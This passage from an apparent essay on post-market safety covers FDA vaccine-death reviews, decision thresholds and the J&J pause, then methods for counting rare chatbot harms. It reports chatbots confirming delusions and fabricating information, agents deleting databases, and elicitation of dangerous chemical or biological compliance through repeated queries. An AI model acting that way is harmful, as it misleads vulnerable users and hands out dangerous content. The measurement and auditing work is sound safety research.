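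He has since argued that the standard for a "certain" vaccine death "is unattainable" (Stieber, 2026, *FDA: 3 young women may have died from COVID-19 vaccines*). For a single death he is largely right, because nobody can test what happens when exposure stops and resumes. That is a reason to compare rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children, or in the same children at different times, but it does not make a "possible" case stronger evidence.

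Both sides support a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind. The staff considered fatal myocarditis new safety information and recommended adding it to the labels of all mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, including a boxed warning. CIDRAP supports the change. Prasad also favoured a boxed warning but wanted more documentation, according to emails quoted in The DisInformation Chronicle's *Senator Johnson Demands Probe of FDA's David Kaslow*. The FDA had not added the warning more than ten months after the recommendation, according to *FDA Official Urged Fatal Myocarditis Warning on COVID Vaccine Labels* in The Defender, an outlet that campaigns against vaccines.

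Prasad left the agency in the spring of 2026. In November, Johnson released a second staff review, covering 88 deaths at ages 18 to 24. KFIZ's *Chairman Johnson Releases Internal FDA Memo on COVID-19 Vaccine Deaths* (2026) reports that the review rated the vaccine a "possible" cause of three deaths, all in women who had received a second dose. Reviewers did not rate it "probable" because viral infection or another cause could also explain the deaths. The review had accidentally left out everyone aged 24, and officials declined to reassign one of its original authors to revise it.

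## Deciding what to do before the evidence is conclusive

The FDA's reviewers did not rate the vaccine a "certain" cause of any child's death, yet they recommended the agency's most prominent warning. These judgments are consistent because a mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken withdrawal, so weaker evidence can justify a warning.

If a $5,000 review of case reports would uncover a harm that costs $5 million when missed, the review is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.1 percent. Staff should therefore investigate many signals that will turn out to be false alarms. Acting on a signal affects patients, so it should require a higher probability of harm, and how much higher depends on the action.

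A fixed p-value is a poor choice for either threshold, because the same p-value can correspond to very different probabilities of harm. In the first section's example, six cases appeared when two were expected, and the p-value was 1.7 percent. Seeing six cases multiplies the odds that the risk has doubled by $2^6 \times e^{-2} \approx 8.7$. If 1 percent of similar alarms involve a real doubling, the probability of harm rises to 8 percent. If 5 percent do, it rises to 31 percent, and if 20 percent do, to 68 percent.

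A p-value also doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Grieve (2024) raises this objection to the conventional error rates in clinical trials in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated how much risk of approving an ineffective drug a regulator should accept. The usual limit is 2.5 percent, but they arrived at 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer.

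Some statisticians object that the starting probability is subjective. The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials describes it as pre-study information, and *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) endorses that description. For a safety alarm, that information includes how similar products behave and how often past alarms were real. People will still disagree about the starting probability, but they can see the source of the disagreement.

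### A rule for acting

Let $p$ be the probability that the product is harmful. Acting on a harmless product causes a loss $C$, for example because patients go without a useful drug. Acting on a harmful one avoids a net loss $H$, which is the harm prevented minus any benefit given up. The expected loss from acting by mistake is $(1-p)C$, and the expected loss from failing to act is $pH$. Acting is better when

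$$pH > (1-p)C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

Pauker and Kassirer developed this rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient with an uncertain diagnosis.

Suppose a vaccine will cause 100 serious illnesses over the next year if it is harmful. A warning would prevent 30 of them, because some people would skip the vaccine and others would get treatment sooner. But those who skipped it would suffer five illnesses that it would have prevented. Withdrawal would prevent all 100 vaccine-caused illnesses, but 60 illnesses that the vaccine would have prevented would occur.

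| | Warning | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine-caused illnesses prevented, if harmful | 30 | 100 |
| Illnesses from lost protection, $C$ | 5 | 60 |
| Net loss avoided if harmful, $H$ | 25 | 40 |
| Threshold, $C/(C+H)$ | 17% | 60% |
| Expected net result at $p$ = 31% | 4 fewer illnesses | 29 more illnesses |

At a 31 percent probability of harm, the regulator should issue a warning but not withdraw the product. Withdrawal is better than doing nothing above 60 percent, but better than a warning only above 79 percent. If the protection lost by withdrawing the product were greater than the harm, $H$ would be negative and even certainty of harm would not justify withdrawal.

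The rule is only as reliable as the estimates of $C$ and $H$, which regulators often lack. Lane says in *How can evidence-based medicine (EBM) methodology support drug withdrawals?* that regulators do not currently model how much harm a withdrawal would prevent.

### What waiting is worth

More data can be valuable when they might change the decision. Suppose a study will establish in two months whether the vaccine is harmful. The regulator could warn now, then withdraw the vaccine if the study finds harm or lift the warning if it doesn't. On average, this plan would prevent about 11 illnesses over the year, about seven more than keeping the warning in place throughout. If the study took 11 months, it would prevent less than one additional illness on average.

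Data help with a decision only if they could change it. In an example from the National Academies, an abnormal exercise test raises the probability of heart disease to 98 percent, and a normal one leaves it at 76 percent. A doctor who would treat at either probability doesn't need the test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) uses two probability thresholds. Doctors neither test nor treat below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

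Regulators can also pause a product while they wait. A pause is a short withdrawal, so it shrinks $C$ and $H$ in the same proportion and by itself leaves the threshold unchanged, at 60 percent in the example. The threshold falls if there is some further advantage, such as an alternative product or a season when delay does little damage, as with RotaShield. A pause may also give doctors time to learn how to recognise and treat the reaction.

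### What regulators do and on what evidence

The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012) concluded that no single standard of evidence fits every decision. American law generally sets stricter requirements for actions with greater consequences. The table gives the typical evidence for each action.

| Response | Evidence that has usually sufficed | Example |
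|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring or a required study | An indication of a possible serious risk | Reports of suicidal thoughts on epilepsy drugs led the FDA to request trial data |
| Warning on the label | Reasonable evidence of a causal link | The trial data showed 1.8 times the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour |
| Boxed warning | Serious reactions in patients, or combined trial results | Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug linked to heart attacks |
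| Restriction to some patients | A serious harm, and a group that still benefits | Trovafloxacin, an antibiotic that damaged the liver |
| Suspension | A few cases of a grave and distinctive illness | Natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, after three brain infections |
| Withdrawal | Often case reports alone | Alosetron, a bowel drug, after 70 serious cases |

The US legal standard for a drug warning is "reasonable evidence", which *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* notes is open to interpretation. About two-thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 relied on spontaneous reports.

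Label changes are much more common than withdrawals. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* found that about half of the medicines with alerts had their labels changed and that a third of the alerts led to restrictions. Between 5 and 7 percent of medicines with alerts leave the market.

Withdrawal is the most drastic step, yet regulators and companies have often based it on case reports, the weakest type of study. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that they relied on case reports for 71 percent of withdrawals and on randomised studies for 6 percent. The share based on case reports fell from 85 percent for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35 percent for those launched between 2000 and 2008. Case reports can be enough when the illness is distinctive and other treatments exist. None of the 7,000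 patients in trials of the antibiotic trovafloxacin had serious liver problems, but the FDA received more than 100 reports of liver damage within seven months of approval. Other antibiotics could treat most of the same infections, so restricting the drug to hospital patients with infections that threatened life or limb did little harm to other patients.

When regulators estimate $C$, they can miss how much a drug helps some patients, as the cases of natalizumab and alosetron show. Natalizumab's maker suspended it in February 2005, after about 8,000 patients had taken it. Patients testified that it had greatly improved their lives, and the FDA let it return in June 2006 but required patients to be registered. Alosetron left the market in November 2000, after three deaths. Many patients wrote that nothing else had helped them, and the FDA later allowed it for women with severe symptoms.

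The right response also depends on whether patients can notice the reaction early and recover by stopping the drug. If they can, a warning may prevent most of the harm. The Institute of Medicine recommends considering this before choosing a stronger measure.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On April 13, 2021, the CDC and FDA recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, reported six cases of clots in the brain's venous sinuses with low platelets after more than 6.8 million doses. All six were women aged 18 to 48 who fell ill 6 to 13 days after vaccination. The agencies wanted to review the cases and to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, might be dangerous for these patients.

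Chance was already an unlikely explanation. At the background rates that the British regulator used, between 1.3 and 4.2 sinus clots of any kind would be expected in the two weeks after 6.8 million doses. If one in ten came with low platelets, at most about 0.4 such cases would be expected, and the probability of six or more occurring by chance would be less than 1 in 100,000. European regulators had also just linked the same syndrome to AstraZeneca's similar vaccine. The main uncertainty was how common the reaction was, and in which groups.

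CDC's outside advisers met the next day to judge whether they knew enough to restrict the vaccine by age or risk factor, according to CDC's minutes. They voted at a second meeting, on April 23. By then there were 15 confirmed cases and 7.98 million recorded doses (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021, *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*). Cases had more than doubled while doses rose by 17 percent, partly because the new count included clots outside the brain. Three patients had died and four were still in intensive care. Thirteen of the 15 were women under 50. The rate in that group was 7.0 per million doses, and it was highest among women in their thirties, at 11.8 per million.

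The advisers compared these risks with the COVID-19 illness that a million doses would prevent over one month:

| Group | Hospital admissions prevented | Intensive care admissions prevented | Deaths prevented | Expected cases of clots with low platelets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–49 | 297 | 56 | 6 | 7 |
| Women 50 and over | 2,454 | 661 | 394 | 1 |
| Men 18–49 | 272 | 51 | 6 | 1 |
| Men 50 and over | 2,821 | 760 | 471 | 0 |

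For people over 50 the decision was easy. For younger women it depended on what else was available, because the table compares the vaccine with no vaccine. If a fifth of clot patients died, as in the first 15 cases, a million doses would cause about 1.4 deaths among women under 50. Waiting a week for protection from another vaccine would lead to about as many deaths, and to about 70 more hospital admissions for COVID-19.

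A second model assumed that Pfizer's and Moderna's mRNA vaccines would remain in use. It estimated the effect over six months of resuming Johnson & Johnson vaccinations at half the earlier pace:

| | All adults | Only people 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| People vaccinated | 9.8 million | 3.6 million |
| Hospital admissions prevented | 3,926 to 9,395 | 1,361 to 3,532 |
| Deaths prevented | 586 to 1,435 | 54 to 257 |
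| Expected cases of clots with low platelets | 26 | 2 |

Vaccinating younger adults would prevent hundreds more deaths, many of them among people they might otherwise infect. Younger women would bear most of the risk, while much of the benefit would go to others.

The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning about the clots. The four dissenters wanted stronger language about women under 50. State and local programmes had been using the single-dose vaccine for homeless people and others who were hard to reach for a second dose, and a restriction would have affected these people most.

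Farizo, Nair and Marks (2022), in *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization*, report 54 cases and eight deaths among people vaccinated by the end of August 2021. The estimated risk had risen further, to 3.8 cases per million doses, twice the overall rate at the end of the pause. In December 2021, the advisers unanimously recommended mRNA vaccines instead. By March 2022, there were 60 cases and nine deaths, and the rate was 3.2 cases per million doses. In May, the FDA limited the vaccine to adults who could not get another COVID-19 vaccine or would refuse one.

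The rate had not risen since December, so the new restriction did not depend on finding a higher risk. Because other vaccines were widely available, $C$ was now close to zero for most people. The FDA's review also raises doubts about one purpose of the pause, since the proportion of patients who died did not fall afterwards and none of those who died had received intravenous heparin.

### Whether the pause reduced vaccination

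The pause directly prevented very few deaths. At the earlier pace, about 1.1 million people would have received the vaccine in those ten days. At the later estimate of 0.57 clot deaths per million doses, we would expect fewer than one clot death among them. Whether the pause did more good than harm therefore depends mostly on how it affected people's later decisions.

In polls that MacNeil and colleagues cite, willingness to take this vaccine fell from 49 to 19 percent. The effect on confidence in other vaccines is disputed.

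Most surveys found little change in vaccine hesitancy after the pause in use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, surveyed 56,193 unvaccinated Americans. Hesitancy was rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, and then levelled off. Hsieh, Rak and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy*, found no significant change in the trend in Census Bureau surveys, although people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety. The COVID States Project, in *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use*, re-interviewed people it had questioned before the pause and found a small shift towards vaccination. That comparison covered 1,143 unvaccinated people,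 according to Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021).

*Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022), a Stanford honours thesis, used data on actual vaccinations and reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated that the pause led to 11 million fewer people being vaccinated by mid-June and as many as 500 additional COVID-19 deaths. But every state paused at once, so the estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without the pause. PolitiFact's *Did Johnson & Johnson pause harm vaccine confidence?* notes that vaccinations might have slowed anyway because the most willing people had already been vaccinated. Marginal Revolution's *The Disastrous J&J Pause* (2021) counters that vaccinations fell in every age group at the same time, even though vaccination rates differed widely between groups.

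That reply is a good argument against relying on the shrinking pool alone, but 11 million people is about 4 percent of American adults and a larger share of those still unvaccinated. Salmon and colleagues counted people who only wanted to wait as hesitant, so their survey should have shown a change that large. A smaller effect is quite possible, and even 1 percent of the deaths in Kohler's upper estimate would be more than the pause directly prevented.

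People also reacted to the pause in opposite ways, which the average doesn't show. In Salmon and colleagues' survey, 64 percent of unvaccinated people who distrusted CDC said the pause made them less willing to take an mRNA vaccine, compared with 22 percent of those who trusted it. Among people who trusted CDC, 47 percent said the pause increased their trust in safety monitoring, and 13 percent said it reduced that trust.

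### Precaution and the cost of false alarms

*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* quotes a well-known statement of the precautionary principle. The principle calls for precautions against threats to health even before science has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. The study suggests regulators often followed this principle. Of the 95 products it found were withdrawn at least partly because of deaths, only eight were withdrawn on the basis of randomised comparisons.

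The Johnson & Johnson figures support early action, because the first estimate of the risk was less than a quarter of the later one. Waiting also exposes more people, and some of the harm is permanent. But a list of withdrawn drugs leaves out the signals that faded as more data came in, so it can't show how often early action was right. If regulators had withdrawn Pfizer's booster over the stroke signal in January 2023, older people would have lost protection because of a risk that a much larger study did not confirm. Withdrawal can also threaten health, as with a rotavirus vaccine in countries where rotavirus killed many children, so the precautionary principle may count against both withdrawing and waiting.

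Avoiding false alarms matters most when a warning might lead patients to stop a treatment they need. In 2008 the FDA's advisers supported a warning about suicidal thoughts in patients taking epilepsy drugs, but voted against a boxed warning after discussing the danger that doctors would prescribe the drugs less. The FDA followed their advice and told patients that stopping the drugs suddenly could cause serious problems.

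Fear of overreaction can also lead officials to tell people too little. CDC's web page about the pause mentioned only "a small number of reports." In *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, Mishra and Dexter (2024) asked 557 unvaccinated people to guess the number, and more than half guessed 100 or more. Publishing the actual count would have taken no extra effort and might have made the pause less alarming.

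### Who bears each mistake

Regulators can expect more blame for acting too late than for acting too early, even if both cause equal harm. The families of people harmed by a product may be able to name it as the cause, but usually nobody can identify the people who fell ill because they went without it. Inaction is also attractive because, as *Safety signals* from the independent drug bulletin Prescrire points out, patients can leave a signal to their doctors, while doctors can leave it to regulators and companies.

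A company has a different bias because it loses sales if it acts, while users suffer most of the harm if it doesn't. In the earlier example, a warning was justified above a 17 percent probability of harm. Suppose the company counts its lost sales as equivalent to ten more illnesses and expects to pay for only half of $H$. Its threshold is then $15/(15+12.5)$, or 55 percent, so it would not warn at a 31 percent probability of harm.

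*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) analyses a similar problem in drug approval. Suppose a trial costs $K$, approval would bring in revenue $R$, and a worthless drug has a probability $\tau$ of passing. Testing worthless drugs is profitable if $\tau R > K$, so a regulator who sets $\tau$ above $K/R$ will attract many worthless candidates. The paper's recommended threshold is about $K/(4R)$, or 1.25 percent for a $50 million trial and $1 billion in revenue. The standard of evidence should thus depend partly on what the company supplying it stands to gain.

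After release, a company can also influence the evidence through how it defines a case, which risk window it chooses and when it publishes the results. For example, the FDA's advisers met in September 2006 to discuss the safety of aprotinin, a drug that reduced bleeding in heart surgery. The manufacturer had commissioned a study of 67,000 patients, but it did not disclose the preliminary results, which linked the drug to deaths and kidney failure, until after the meeting.

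Such choices are harder to distort if the rules are set before the first reports arrive. The rules can specify how many reports trigger a review, what probability of harm triggers each response, who decides, and when the company must share its data. Estimating $p$, $C$ and $H$ separately also shows whether someone refused to act because the evidence was weak or because they judged the benefits to be worth the risk. A later section proposes rules for AI developers, who have the same conflict of interest.

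Fixed rules can fail when nobody anticipated the harm, as with clots and low platelets after AstraZeneca's vaccine. A company therefore needs some freedom to depart from the rules. One safeguard is to let it respond more strongly than the rules require on its own authority, but to require outside approval for a weaker response.

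## Counting rare harms from a deployed AI model

Chatbot use has no unit like a vaccine dose, which is easy to count and starts a risk window on a known date. People may use a chatbot for ten minutes or eight hours, stop for a month, and return to find a different model under the same name. Before analysts can compare the number of harms with an expected count, they have to choose a unit of use, decide which events to count, and set how long after use an event still qualifies.

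### Users, conversations, messages and tasks

Suppose a million people use a chatbot in one week, holding 10 million conversations and sending 100 million messages. Signs of psychosis appear in 700 users, 2,000 conversations and 10,000 messages. The rate is then 0.07 percent of users, 0.02 percent of conversations or 0.01 percent of messages. All three are correct, but one can change while the others stay the same. If a new feature leads everyone to send twice as many ordinary messages in the same conversations, the rate per message halves even though just as many users show signs of psychosis.

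Users are the natural unit for counting harms that happen to a person, such as a hospital admission. Messages are better for judging how often the model gives bad responses. Conversations are convenient to analyse, but counting by conversation can split one crisis into several pieces that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes users who show subtle signs of harmful intent in one conversation and then make a related request in another. That request looks innocent to anyone who reads only the second conversation.

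A rate per user also needs a time period, because the same weekly rate can come from a small group with lasting problems or a large group with brief ones. If 0.07 percent of users show signs of psychosis in a given week, the share over a year could be 0.07 percent, if the same people show them every week, or as much as 3.6 percent, if different people do each week.

Time spent may matter more than any of these. Teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2 percent use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (The Indian Express). If the danger lies in very long sessions, most users counted in a per-user rate were hardly at risk, and a large increase in harm among heavy users would barely change the rate.

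Agents carry out jobs such as editing code, so the task is the obvious unit for counting their harms, but a task with 500 steps has many more chances to go wrong than a task with five. The rate per task can therefore rise as agents take on longer jobs, even if each step becomes safer. An agent's logs may record the harm itself, such as a deleted database, which helps surveillance.

### Why logs rarely show the outcome

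With chatbots, the log usually stops before the harm.

| Event counted | Example | Visible in the log? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | The model confirms a delusion | Yes | The user may ignore it |
| Risky conversation | The user describes a plan for suicide | Often | The user may have had the plan already |
| Real-world injury | A hospital admission or a death | Rarely | The company has no medical records to check |

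A harmful output is closer to a faulty batch than to an adverse event, because something is wrong with the product but nobody has necessarily been hurt. A risky conversation may involve no fault in the product. Only injuries correspond to what VAERS or the Vaccine Safety Datalink counts, and developers can observe them least often of the three. If a user dies, for example, the developer may see only that the messages stop, which also happens when a user loses interest.

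In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure outcomes more directly by studying conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They counted conversations that could lead the user to false beliefs, which they call "reality distortion potential", and those with signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. They treat the second count as a lower bound. People may act on bad advice without realising it was bad, or realise it and never come back to say so.

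Missing outcomes are a problem even for AI that makes checkable predictions. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses hospital software that predicts diagnoses and risks. A hospital can in principle compare each prediction with what happened to the patient, but the outcome data are often late, expensive to obtain or never available. The paper cites a review that found only 9 percent of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

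### The published rates

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gave estimates for three kinds of risky conversation. Sharma and colleagues published rates for Claude from 1.5 million conversations held between December 12 and 19, 2025.

| Company | Event | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly users | 0.07% |
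| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Messages | 0.01% |
| OpenAI | Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent | Messages | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| Anthropic | Severe reality distortion potential | Conversations | 0.076% |
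| Anthropic | Signs that the user's beliefs were actually distorted | Conversations | 0.048% |
| Anthropic | Severe vulnerability of the user | Conversations | About 0.3% |

OpenAI's 0.07 percent and Anthropic's 0.076 percent measure different things. OpenAI's figure counts people by their apparent state, whatever ChatGPT replied. Anthropic's counts conversations by what Claude did, and includes cases where Claude made up information as well as cases where it confirmed a delusion. Even OpenAI's two suicide figures use different units, and they also count different events, because only the figure for messages includes implicit signs.

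Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so the small percentages OpenAI estimates correspond to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning. These people showed such signs while using ChatGPT, but many would have shown them anyway.

The overall rate also depends on what people use the chatbot for. About 8 percent of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. For software development, which made up about 40 percent of use, the figure was below 1 percent. If many more programmers sign up, the overall rate falls even if the model behaves the same way in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

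OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers. It called the prevalence figures an initial analysis and said that they might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable.

Most of what OpenAI has published since then measures something other than prevalence. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) raised its figure for weekly users to more than 900 million but gave no new prevalence. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported that newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in about 99 percent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86 percent for an earlier model.

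Such scores can help compare two models on the same test, but they are not rates of harm among users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable answers on mental health rose from 27 to 93 percent between two versions of GPT-5. The company built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it says the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI gave a similar warning about its 2026 tests of voice models. As corrected in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also states that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

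### How a good detector gets a rare event wrong

Nobody can read 100 million messages, so companies use a detector. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of other users it doesn't flag. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.07 percent, the sensitivity is 90 percent and the specificity is 99.9 percent. Among a million users, 700 are real cases, of which the detector flags 630 and misses 70. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,300 users, which adds 999 false positives.

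The company sees 1,629 flagged users, an apparent prevalence of 0.163 percent, which is more than twice the true prevalence. The positive predictive value is $630/1{,}629$, or 39 percent, so most flagged users are not real cases. Those users might be novelists, psychology students or people worried about a relative.

| Specificity | False positives per million users | Apparent prevalence | Positive predictive value |
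|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.073% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.163% | 39% |
| 99.8% | 1,999 | 0.263% | 24% |
| 99% | 9,993 | 1.06% | 6% |

Lowering the specificity from 99.9 to 99.8 percent adds 0.1 percentage points to the apparent prevalence, which is more than the true rate. Sensitivity matters far less here, since a drop from 90 to 80 percent would lower the apparent prevalence by only 0.007 points. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in a footnote, saying it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

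The post does not give its detector's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't tell how far 0.07 percent is from the true rate. If that figure is the share of users flagged, a detector with 99.93 percent specificity could produce it with no real cases. If the detector flagged no one wrongly but found only half the real cases, the true rate would be 0.14 percent.

False positives also make real changes look smaller. If a new model doubles the true prevalence from 0.07 to 0.14 percent, the apparent prevalence with the detector above rises from 0.163 to 0.226 percent, so a relative risk of 2 looks like 1.4. Changing the detector can also create a false increase. If an update lowers its specificity from 99.9 to 99.85 percent, the number of flagged users rises by 31 percent with no change in anyone's health. Developers who replace a detector should therefore run the old and new versions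 on the same conversations before comparing one month with the next.

A sequential test does not protect against such errors (see the section on repeated looks). With hundreds of millions of users, a shift of 0.05 points in specificity would trigger an alarm almost at once.

Outsiders can sometimes test a detector by posing as users. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews children's media, created more than a dozen accounts to check whether ChatGPT for Teens alerts parents to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. According to The Indian Express, none of the test accounts produced a timely alert. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked long enough. Such a test can expose poor sensitivity, but a dozen or so accounts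 are too few to measure a false-positive rate near 0.1 percent.

### Correcting the count

If the detector's error rates are known, analysts can work backwards. Let $p$ be the true prevalence, $a$ the apparent prevalence, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. The flagged users are the real cases found plus the false positives:

$$a = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

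$$p = \frac{a+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

In the example, $(0.00163+0.999-1)/(0.9+0.999-1)$ gives back 0.07 percent, but the estimate is accurate only if the assumed specificity is. With the same flagged users, an assumed specificity of 99.95 percent gives 0.126 percent, and 99.85 percent gives 0.014 percent. At 99.8 percent the estimate is negative, so it is at least clear that an input must be wrong.

Measuring specificity precisely enough requires a large sample. To estimate a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent to within 0.01 percentage points, reviewers would have to check about 384,000 users who are not cases.

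### Auditing by stratified human review

A cheaper approach is to have people review separate samples of flagged and unflagged users, then multiply the share of real cases in each sample by the size of its group. Adding the two results gives an estimate of the total number of real cases without a separate figure for specificity.

Suppose clinicians review 400 of the 1,629 flagged users and judge 155 to be real cases. Applying that rate to all the flagged users gives about 630 real cases, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 550 to 710, so the 400 reviews remove most of the uncertainty about false positives.

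Cases among the unflagged users are much harder to count, because only 70 of these 998,371 users are real cases. If clinicians review 2,000 of them and find none, the upper limit from the rule of three is still about 1,500 missed cases. Lowering that limit to 100 would take 30,000 reviews with no cases found, but a sample that large would probably include about two.

Reviewers are likely to find more missed cases if they sample heavily just below the detector's threshold. If 60 of the 70 missed cases are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged users, reviewing 2,000 of those users should find about 12. This works only for cases that the detector nearly caught. To find cases it doesn't recognise at all, the company needs an independent source, such as complaints from families. It can then use the capture-recapture method from the RotaShield section.

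Reviewers make mistakes too. If clinicians wrongly call one harmless user in 500 a case, a review of 2,000 unflagged users will produce four false cases, which scale up to about 2,000 in the million. Every positive therefore needs a second, independent reading. In OpenAI's work, experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a response was desirable, which may be easier or harder to judge than whether a transcript shows psychosis.

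Sharma and colleagues compared their detector's ratings with human ratings on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 percent of the detector's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This measure counts a moderate conversation rated as severe as a match, and such errors could account for much of a rate as low as 0.076 percent. If 2 percent of conversations were moderate and the detector rated one in 50 of them as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.04 percent.

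The weighting step is easy to forget. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts and flagged 575,000 as describing harm from AI. Two researchers then reviewed 50 flagged and 50 unflagged posts. The published precision of 0.70 and recall of 0.97 imply that 35 of the flagged posts and one of the unflagged posts did describe such harm.

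The recall of 0.97 gives the two samples equal weight, but the unflagged group is about nine times larger. One miss in 50 unflagged posts implies roughly 100,000 misses among about 5.1 million, compared with 400,000 posts found correctly, which puts the filter's recall at about 80 percent. Because this estimate depends on a single missed post, its 95 percent interval runs from about 42 to 99 percent, and a sample of 50 unflagged posts is too small to show whether the filter is excellent.

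### Forecasting failures that testing has not produced

An audit can only count what has already happened. Before release, or when a failure is so rare that no detector has flagged it, developers can try to extrapolate. The method of Jones and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, does this using a quantity that ordinary pass-or-fail tests discard.

A model asked the same dangerous question 10,000 times may refuse 9,999 times and comply once. The query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model complies, is then about 1 in 10,000, and a single test would almost certainly record a refusal. Most of the danger at large scale comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method estimates how the highest probability grows as people send more queries.

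It converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and assumes that among the riskiest queries the share $S$ with a score above $\psi$ follows a straight line on a log scale:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx \alpha\psi + \beta$$

The slope $\alpha$ is negative. The team fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ then gives the score to expect from the riskiest of $n$ queries:

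$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + \beta}{\alpha}$$

In this invented example, each tenfold increase in queries reduces $-\ln p$ for the riskiest query by a third:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who had simply run each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have seen no failures.

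Failures can occur even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, the probability of at least one failure is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 63 percent.

For the main test, the team generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and checked forecasts from small samples against the rest. Across all sample sizes, the forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. An underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, made from 1,000 queries for deployments of up to 500,000, were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300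 for the simpler method.

Those errors are tolerable when there is no other estimate, but the tests were easier than real deployment. The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones covers six. In the tests, the test and deployment queries came from the same source, whereas real users change their behaviour and attackers adapt when an attempt fails. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can change its slope. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise the bad output, which is easier for a chemical's name than for subtle encouragement of a delusion over 200 messages.

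The team suggests running the same calculation on real queries after release. That would reduce the mismatch between test and deployment, and a rising maximum could warn of a failure before the first one occurs.

### Complaints, incident databases and social media

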